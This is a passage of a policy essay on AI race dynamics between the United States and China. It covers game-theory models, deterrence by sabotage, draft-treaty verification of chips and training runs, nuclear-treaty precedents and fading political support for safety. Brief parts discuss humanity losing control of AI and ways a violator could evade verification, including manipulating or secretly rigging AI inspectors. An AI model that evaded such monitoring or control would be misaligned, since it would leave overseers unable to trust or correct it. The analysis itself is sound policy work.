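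These results depend heavily on how much the winner takes. If a lone racer got 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 2%, and the same research would have left both states willing to develop slowly. The example also treats slow development as risk-free. If it carried some risk too, safety research would reduce that risk and make slowing more attractive. The example also assumes that the states choose only once, without seeing each other's choice, whereas real governments can watch and respond.

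### What other models find

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND find a similar threshold. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 30% of the difference between A and B. If c is more than that, they are in a game like the stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable too.

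In the RAND model, the danger, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by joining in, and always wants to. In the constructed example, two racers are more dangerous than one, so restraint can be the best response to a racing rival when the risk is high enough.

In a repeated version of RAND's game, each country can punish the other for accelerating. The threat of punishment helps much less than in trade disputes, because the game ends when somebody builds AGI. Cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and harder when AGI seems close. If that is right, governments should negotiate early, without waiting to agree on how serious the danger is.

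Other studies also find that high risk favours restraint. In a simplified version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), only unsafe development is stable if the risk is below about 52%, and only safe development is stable above 92%. These figures are much higher than 10% mainly because a disaster in that game takes away only a player's winnings. If L were 0 in the constructed example, its threshold would be 50%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

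A forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), applies this reasoning to what company leaders believe. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is an assurance game once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more. However, the essay's case for cooperation weakens as alignment improves, because the chance of losing control falls. If safety methods kept pace with capabilities, the race could become a prisoner's dilemma.

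The essay also points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The same is true in the constructed example, because a state there compares racing alone with mutual slowing, and it is not left behind in either case. But fear of being left behind does affect how much trust a state needs. If the losing state got −1 instead of 0, so that two racers who avoided disaster could expect 0 on average, a state would have to be about 55% sure that its rival would slow down too before doing so itself, up from 26%.

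Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a result close to the constructed one in a more detailed model. When rivals are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may help less than expected, or even increase the danger, because the rivals start to use them. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster.

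But safety progress can also favour restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. Danger arises only if the leading firm goes beyond the level that safety research has reached. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by slowing capability gains so that safety research can keep up. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and both are equilibria in between. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

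These results differ because safety research has a different effect in each case. In the constructed example, it makes recklessness less dangerous, for example by containing the damage from an untested model, but leaves the reward for caution unchanged. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it lets careful firms move faster, for example by cutting the time for testing a model from three months to three days. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the distinction, since halving how far precautions set a team back in the race has the same effect as doubling µ. Governments that fund safety research would do well to favour work that saves careful developers time.

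Restraint also depends on how quickly rivals can see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, neither dares to go first, and both continue until disaster. Racing is also the only equilibrium if the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

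All these models reduce a government to a single player with fixed aims. We can use them to find out which beliefs would make restraint stable, but not what officials in Washington or Beijing believe.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues, writing about the United States and China, argue that a race could end badly in three ways. One is that the country that starts it may lose, because provoking a race may help to create the rival that overtakes it. American politicians often speak as if the only alternatives were winning and not trying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

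War is the second danger. Missiles and aircraft are fairly easy to count, but estimates of what an AI system can do are often wrong, so two governments could each go into a crisis expecting to win. A race would also leave leaders less time to think and encourage armies to automate decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find the idea attractive. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

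*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether faster AI development makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that it could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

The third danger is that humanity loses control of the systems. A race would leave less time for alignment research and draw money and people away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, making mistakes harder for outsiders to notice. The number of possible racers makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

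If safety methods kept pace with capabilities, the third danger would shrink wherever developers used them, but the other two would remain. This limits how far safety research could lower p in the constructed example.

### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but conclude that the more careful country should race and win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024. He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to do extra alignment work. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a deal. According to Amadori and colleagues, the offer would include non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on who may build superintelligence.

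Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could work earlier. He reasons that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that they might never recover from falling a few months behind, so each would be tempted to break out of it. Amodei, of Anthropic, has made a related argument, writing that companies in democracies need better models than China's and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He favours export controls (legal limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad) to keep that lead. By September 2026 he was also calling for companies to pace frontier development.

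Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the strategy some support. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is complete, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one with an advantage of 1 takes full precautions, so a leader with no close rival can be careful. The pause in American cryptography research that news organisations reported in December 2026 would be a small example of using a lead to take precautions.

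But a leader that uses its lead to work on safety also shrinks that lead. In the same model, a smaller lead gives it less reason to stay careful, so the pressure to speed up returns while the safety work is under way. Stafford and colleagues find that a follower that is very hostile to the leader, and not far behind, will cut corners to gamble for victory. Discouraging the follower would take a large lead, which is also what the follower would fear most.

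Rendall and colleagues also object that China might attack before the United States finished, and that Aschenbrenner does not explain how Washington would then disarm or intimidate a nuclear power without unacceptable consequences. They argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They add that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

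### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, which they compare to "global Russian roulette". They propose that states instead deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that came close to achieving it. Rivals would do this perhaps by cyberattack and, if necessary, by striking the project's data centres.

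The threat of sabotage could deter racing without being certain to succeed. In the constructed example, after the safety research, a lone racer expects a payoff of 0.75. If sabotage left the racer with no prize just over a quarter of the time, and the risk of disaster stayed the same, racing alone would be worth no more than slowing. Deterrence could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game without a treaty. It also relies on rivals' fear of each other, which is more common than goodwill between them.

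It is hard to make the threat believable. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Bombing data centres might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over computers that appear to be doing ordinary work. Rendall and colleagues also cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

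The threat of attack would be more believable if one side could see that the other's systems were rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in power. Even a government that doubts a rival would attack may not want to take the risk.

Timing makes AI harder to deter than nuclear attack. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if it does use them, its rival can retaliate. Hunter Ash, quoted in the forum essay as an opponent of its view, argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so retaliation would come too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's threat avoids this problem because it targets projects still under way. But the threatening state then has to know how far a project has got. It loses if it waits too long, but acting too soon may start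 a war over a model that would never have given its rival dominance.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States should prepare to survive whatever happens in the race rather than try to win or slow it. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Good enough defences would reduce what a lone racer could win, and in the constructed example a smaller prize was enough to keep both states slow. But a country that can withstand retaliation is also better placed to strike first, so its rivals would want to know whether the defences were meant to support an attack.

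## What rivals can share, and how they could check each other

A government that wants to prove it is holding back, or to share safety methods that make caution easier, has to let a rival learn something. It will worry about what else the rival might learn.

Enemies have sometimes decided that sharing safety technology was worth the risk. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

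### How sharing safety research can backfire

AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology they protect. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working together. Shared work may make AI more capable everywhere, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. This method, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, made models both better behaved and more useful. Shared work may also help one rival more than the other. It may expose secrets unrelated to AI, since a joint study of how AI could attack power grids might require each country to describe its own grid. Finally, a partner might use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

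Bucknall and colleagues apply these criteria to four areas of research and find two less risky for rivals to work on together. One is protocols, or written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Protocols mostly record what everybody already knows, so a rival learns little from helping to write them. However, governments may try to shape the standards to favor their own companies.

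Rivals could also share research on verification. A tool that proves how much computing power a developer used doesn't make anyone's model more capable. However, building the tool into hardware may require each side to describe its chips, and one side could hide a flaw in the tool that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

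Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share. If two countries build a computing cluster for safety experiments, either could use it to train a dangerous model. Testers often have to find ways to get a model's best performance, and sharing these methods may improve a rival's models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also reveal what a country knows about attack and defence, while tests for false or biased answers reveal much less.

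This ranking considers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. Protocols are safe largely because they contain little that is new, so they may also achieve little. Evaluations have probably become more sensitive since the paper appeared in April 2025. If Chinese officials had taken part in the tests that revealed the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, they would have learned of the weaknesses as soon as the American government did.

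Many scientists are nevertheless willing to share evaluations. More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the resulting agenda, as did staff of Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese research institutes. The agenda lists verification, standards for managing risk and certain risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest in which competitors lose little by working together. Its priorities include common thresholds for unacceptable risk and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users cannot easily train it back in.

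The contributors compared AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. The comparison works well for accidents, which can damage trust in the whole industry, but less well for military uses, because a government may want its own AI to have the same capabilities it fears in a rival's. The contributors also noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

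### What an agreement could limit

An agreement between rivals could limit who has large amounts of computing power, how large a training run may be, what research people may do, and how developers use finished models. Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on research, because outsiders can see buildings and power lines but can hardly see ideas. Some promises are almost impossible to check. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can inspect the software in the other's command system.

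A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what checking a strict agreement would involve. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

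Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. If safety methods did keep pace with capabilities, this reason would no longer apply. They argue that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and concentrated power, but a milder agreement might address those risks with fewer downsides. It would still require many of the mechanisms they describe.

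### Counting chips

The draft would give each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many AI data centres use, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would need serial numbers, sales records, access to buildings and two weeks' notice before anybody moved a chip.

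New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them. But China's chip industry is growing, and inspectors would need access to its factories too.

Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate a site with 100,000 H100s easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore spread its chips across small sites.

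The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. It estimates that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach that limit, so a hidden site with 1,000 of them, which inspectors might well miss, could break the ban in about 12 days. But a run 100 times larger would take the same site more than three years, so breaking the ban would not necessarily produce a frontier model unless training methods improve.

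Searches for hidden chips can also reveal too much. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may learn how its security system works, which would help with a later break-in. Armies and intelligence agencies will be especially reluctant to admit foreigners, so the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, although those are the sites a rival would most want to inspect.

### Watching training runs

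The draft sets different rules for different sizes of training run:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about three times the permitted amount of computing to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

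For a training run that needs approval, the developer would show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could approve only techniques on an agreed list. They could also ask for copies of the model during training. The coalition's technical staff could pause the run if the model behaved worryingly.

Inspectors also have to make sure nobody is training a model without telling them. They could measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of its work to see whether the results match what the operator declared. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could allow only slow cables at sites that just run models for customers. If they still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

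A developer might evade these checks by splitting a large run into pieces that each look harmless. For honest developers, the greater problem is keeping their code and data secret, because these are among their most valuable possessions. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data out of the building, but a skilled Chinese engineer who had read an American company's code would still remember how it worked.

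### Checking research and finished models

Limits on computing power would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or help people train it outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the halt last.

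They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations, much as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

These checks could still miss a small team with a new idea and ordinary computers. A government could also use a register of scientists and their activities to control people it dislikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think that an unchecked race to superintelligence would give more power to fewer people.

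The draft says little about how people use existing models, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption has become much less plausible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected to automate AI research fully by 2028. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models did far better than two human researchers given a similar amount of time. If models already in use can do the research, a limit on training leaves a large gap, and to close it inspectors would have to monitor what people ask those models to do.

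If safety methods kept pace with capabilities, governments would have less reason to ban large training runs and more reason to check that every developer used the methods. Checking this could be harder than counting chips, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether or not the model it trains is carefully tested. Inspectors would need the test results, evidence that the developer had not altered them, and a way to confirm that the model in use was the one that passed. A government might accept such inspections for a commercial chatbot but would probably refuse them for a military system.

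### Preparing the tools before the agreement

Better tools could let inspectors confirm that a rival is keeping an agreement without seeing everything the rival does. IFP describes four, and each has possible weaknesses.

| Method | What it does | How a violator might evade it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre meters | Record signals such as power use, from which inspectors infer the type of work | Disguise training as ordinary use | When a company trains models, and on what scale |
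| Mechanisms inside chips | Support limited claims about how the chips are working | Tamper with the chips or use undeclared ones | Details of chip design |
| Spot checks | Rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches expectations | Keep forbidden work on machines outside the sample | Code and data, if the rerun is not secure |
| AI inspectors | Search private records, report only whether anyone broke the agreement, then erase what they read | Supply false records or manipulate the inspector | Whatever its makers secretly built it to pass on |

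None of these methods is mature. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

IFP therefore recommends that the United States start building the tools now, without committing to an agreement. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would lead a consortium with industry and set up hardware on which engineers could build and break prototypes. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most university laboratories cannot afford this work. The consortium would also build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, to find out whether the methods work together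 at a reasonable cost.

One recommendation is a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their computing clusters, then win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team did. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in verification methods before a hostile government does. But a prize is a much smaller incentive than military advantage, so a method that survives the contest could still fail in practice.

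IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to learn where foreign computing power is and what it is used for, partly because a crisis might force governments to make a deal before the tools are ready. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and IFP recommends using the dialogue to discuss which tools each side would accept. Other countries would have to take part, because American and Chinese companies use data centres abroad. According to the White House, a Chinese company trained the Kimi K3 model on American chips in Thailand.

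IFP also wants tighter export controls, which may make this cooperation harder. The controls are meant to extend the American lead, which IFP puts at about eight months, and to strengthen America's position in negotiations. But they also give China a reason to build a separate chip industry, which foreign inspectors would know less about. Chinese officials may also doubt that a country trying to extend its lead would ever agree to limit it.

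### Vetoes and enforcement

A check is useful only if someone can order it when a government objects. Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects another of cheating could request an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But a council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. As written, the treaty would let either government block an inspection of its own territory.

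The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues designed their council to reflect the power of the two countries, neither of which is likely to sign a treaty whose decisions it cannot block. They expect each country to rely heavily on its own spies and satellites, so an accuser might not want to show anyone its strongest evidence of cheating.

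Punishments would begin with sanctions and could go as far as sabotage, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. That might work against a small state, but a nuclear power such as the United States or China is unlikely to accept an attack calmly just because a treaty allows it.

A country could leave the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A great power that left because it no longer trusted the others would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They also accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign, and propose reaching the treaty in stages.

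### MacAskill's one-month pause

The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less in a 2026 note for the research organisation Forethought. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once AI was about to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, would decide when that point had come. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and the problems it might bring, such as new weapons and threats to democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

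The leader would lose little from a short pause as long as its lead was longer than a month. MacAskill argues that a pause would also give rivals less reason to steal models or attack, and that people would negotiate better if they had advanced AI to advise them and clearer evidence of what was coming. The US government would probably still make the main decisions. A critic could object that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill answers that American leaders might keep their word anyway, or that the convention could include ways to enforce the treaties, such as developing AI jointly from then on.

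The note does not explain how countries would prove that they had paused. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days just to collect and register chips, about four times the length of the pause, so the necessary checks would have to exist beforehand. But the checks could be less thorough than those for a long halt, because a rival that secretly worked through the pause would gain about a month rather than years. MacAskill, who calls the proposal work in progress, concedes that it would not help if AI advanced so fast that the pause came too late.

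### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear treaties show that bitter rivals can accept close inspection. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each watch the gates of certain missile factories in the other country for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes x-ray them, without entering the factory. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

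Governments also based their promises on what they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990, two years after scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. This history supports IFP's case for preparing verification early.

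Inspection did not make the treaties permanent. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can warn that a country is cheating, but other governments still have to decide what to do about it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. Its members meet every five years and exchange some information voluntarily, but no international body checks their laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian organisations. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated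 meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose defence and commercial secrets. An AI agreement would face both objections. The convention has still had some value, since hardly any government now openly defends having biological weapons. An AI agreement without inspections could likewise make reckless development disreputable, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's secret project.

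### Why AI may become harder to check

AI currently resembles nuclear weapons in one helpful way. Frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, just as bomb-makers need nuclear material that is hard to produce. AI is more like biology in other ways, because private companies own most of the equipment, people use it mainly for peaceful purposes, and a data centre that runs chatbots one day may be able to train a model the next.

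AI is also becoming less like nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. IFP suggests that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would cut the time to two years or less. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train such a model in about a week. To keep up with even the slower rate, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one within three years.

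The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this, so its limits on chips and training depend on that ban, which inspectors would find harder to check than any other promise. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink to a third every year, and nuclear inspectors could use much the same methods for decades. An AI agreement would need frequent revision, and each revision would give its members another chance to disagree.

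Open-weight models create a different difficulty because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file, whereas inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the training limit in their draft by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. The draft is meant to prevent extensive retraining of these models, but not their continued use. If a published model were dangerous without retraining, inspecting data centres would not be enough, because people could run it on unmonitored chips.

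Governments may have little time to act before this happens. IFP estimates that open-weight and Chinese models trail the frontier by about eight months, so an ability that first appears in a closely guarded American model may be available to download within a year. An agreement reached in 2028 could limit later models but could not recall those that developers published in 2026 and 2027.

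## Whether political support for safety lasts if nothing goes badly wrong

Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to pay inspectors and enforce the rules every year, even in years when inspectors found nothing wrong. Voters and officials might then start to question the expense. Such years would be common if safety methods kept pace with capabilities, so technical success could weaken the political support that safety still needs.

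### The complacency argument

When prevention works, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented, but its costs are easy to see. A finance minister looking for savings notices that an AI testing agency has found no serious danger in five years. Companies complain that its tests have only delayed their products. The minister cuts the agency's budget a little, no disaster follows, and the next cut is easier. By the time a dangerous model arrives, the agency may no longer employ anyone who can recognise it.

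Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. That success might also be temporary, because an aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

*Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) explains why people underrate disasters that have not happened lately. They judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they take a long run without accidents as evidence that their habits are safe. After many successful flights, NASA officials worried less and less about small flaws in the space shuttle, until Challenger broke apart in 1986. Politicians also have reason to delay, because a rare disaster will probably come after they leave office and they will get little credit for preventing it.

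### Nuclear peace as skill or luck

Rendall's main example is nuclear deterrence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the scholars Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman take this as evidence that deterrence is reliable. Rendall thinks luck has played a part too. Planes land safely mostly because of the pilots and engineers, but they occasionally crash, and an airline cannot expect to avoid a crash forever.

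If the risk of nuclear war were the same every year, it would be easy to work out how surprising 81 years of nuclear peace are.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war from 1945 to 2026 | Chance of war in the next 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 18% |
| 1% | 44% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | Over 99% |

The peace is only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure over the higher one. It is strong evidence against a risk of 5%. Waltz and Freedman can fairly say that deterrence has not been very unreliable, but the record does not show that it will last.

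Rendall thinks the yearly risk is probably nearer to 1% than to 0.0001%, and concludes that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. That condition is important because if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be about 14%. Rendall accepts that a lasting peace or new technology could reduce the risk enough, but complains that neither governments nor the public make this a priority.

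We could learn even less from a period without catastrophe in the case of AI. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance of five years without one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so good behaviour by last year's models is weak evidence about next year's. But AI systems fail in small ways much more often than deterrence does, so people are reminded of the danger more often.

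### Worry and priority

Rendall's survey evidence suggests that people can stay worried for decades without demanding much action. In two surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them during their lifetimes at close to 50%. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the country's most important danger, the most common explanation was that it was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were immediate problems. Many people also doubt that anything can be done, and blame other countries for the lack of progress.

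Nuclear war became a priority for a few years without anybody fighting one. In the mid-1980s, many Americans ranked it among the country's most important problems. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was also deeply concerned about it, and this was one reason he made overtures to the West. The 1987 missile treaty, which placed inspectors at factory gates, dates from this period. Governments don't always need a catastrophe before they act, but the periods when they are willing to act without one may be short.

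Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argued in 2025 that Americans support safety rules when pollsters ask about them but do not mention AI safety when asked which issues matter most. Politicians who want faster development can appeal to things voters already care about, such as economic growth and American strength. Leicht saw no easy way around this, because neither main party had made AI safety its cause, and quiet deals between the parties work best for cheap measures, and many safety measures are not cheap.

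By autumn 2026, public concern about AI was high in the US. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures don't refute Leicht. Both questions are about AI alone, so they don't show whether people care more about AI than about prices or health care. The 73% also combines people who are very worried with those who are only somewhat worried. Neither result shows what people would give up for slower development, or how AI affected votes in the November 2026 midterms. But agreement across the parties makes a safety law less risky for a politician of either party than it was when Leicht wrote.

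### How the G7 turned from risk to opportunity

Leaders' priorities can change faster than public opinion. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) traces how the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has written about AI. Its documents from 2016 to 2018 were mostly about benefits. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. The code recommended testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. In 2024, G7 documents covered both risks and benefits.

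At their 2025 summit in Canada, G7 leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety". It is mainly about the strain AI puts on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology. It does not mention biological threats or fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI).

Complacency explains only part of this change. Kraus cites growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable, which may have made warnings seem less urgent. But he gives more weight to competition with China, pressure from industry and the Trump administration's hostility to regulation. France had changed its position before Trump won the 2024 election. It proposed extending the European Union's AI law to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy about 18 months later in arguing that developers should regulate themselves. In between,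 investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, lobbied for lighter rules.

The lapse of a pledge about elections fits the complacency argument better. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies promised to limit the risks AI posed to that year's elections. The pledge expired at the end of the year, and nobody replaced it at the next conference. Perhaps the companies thought the danger had passed, although the change of government in Washington could also explain why they didn't renew it.

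G7 leaders lost interest in AI safety and stopped writing about it while the problem was unsolved and the risks were still growing. Political support can therefore fade even when no apparent success has falsely reassured leaders.

### Institutions, liability and everyday harms

Laws and agencies can survive a change in political mood better than declarations can. Kraus notes that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes still existed in 2026 and had staff who knew how to test models.

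Aviation institutions keep safety work going whether or not the public is paying attention. Pilots report near misses, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and engineers and pilots learn these habits as part of their profession. But aviation has advantages that frontier AI lacks. Accidents happen often enough for the industry to learn from them, and no single accident destroys the industry or threatens everyone on Earth.

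Even good institutions can weaken during a long safe period. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. The regulator had kept its legal powers but had come to rely heavily on the company it was supposed to check.

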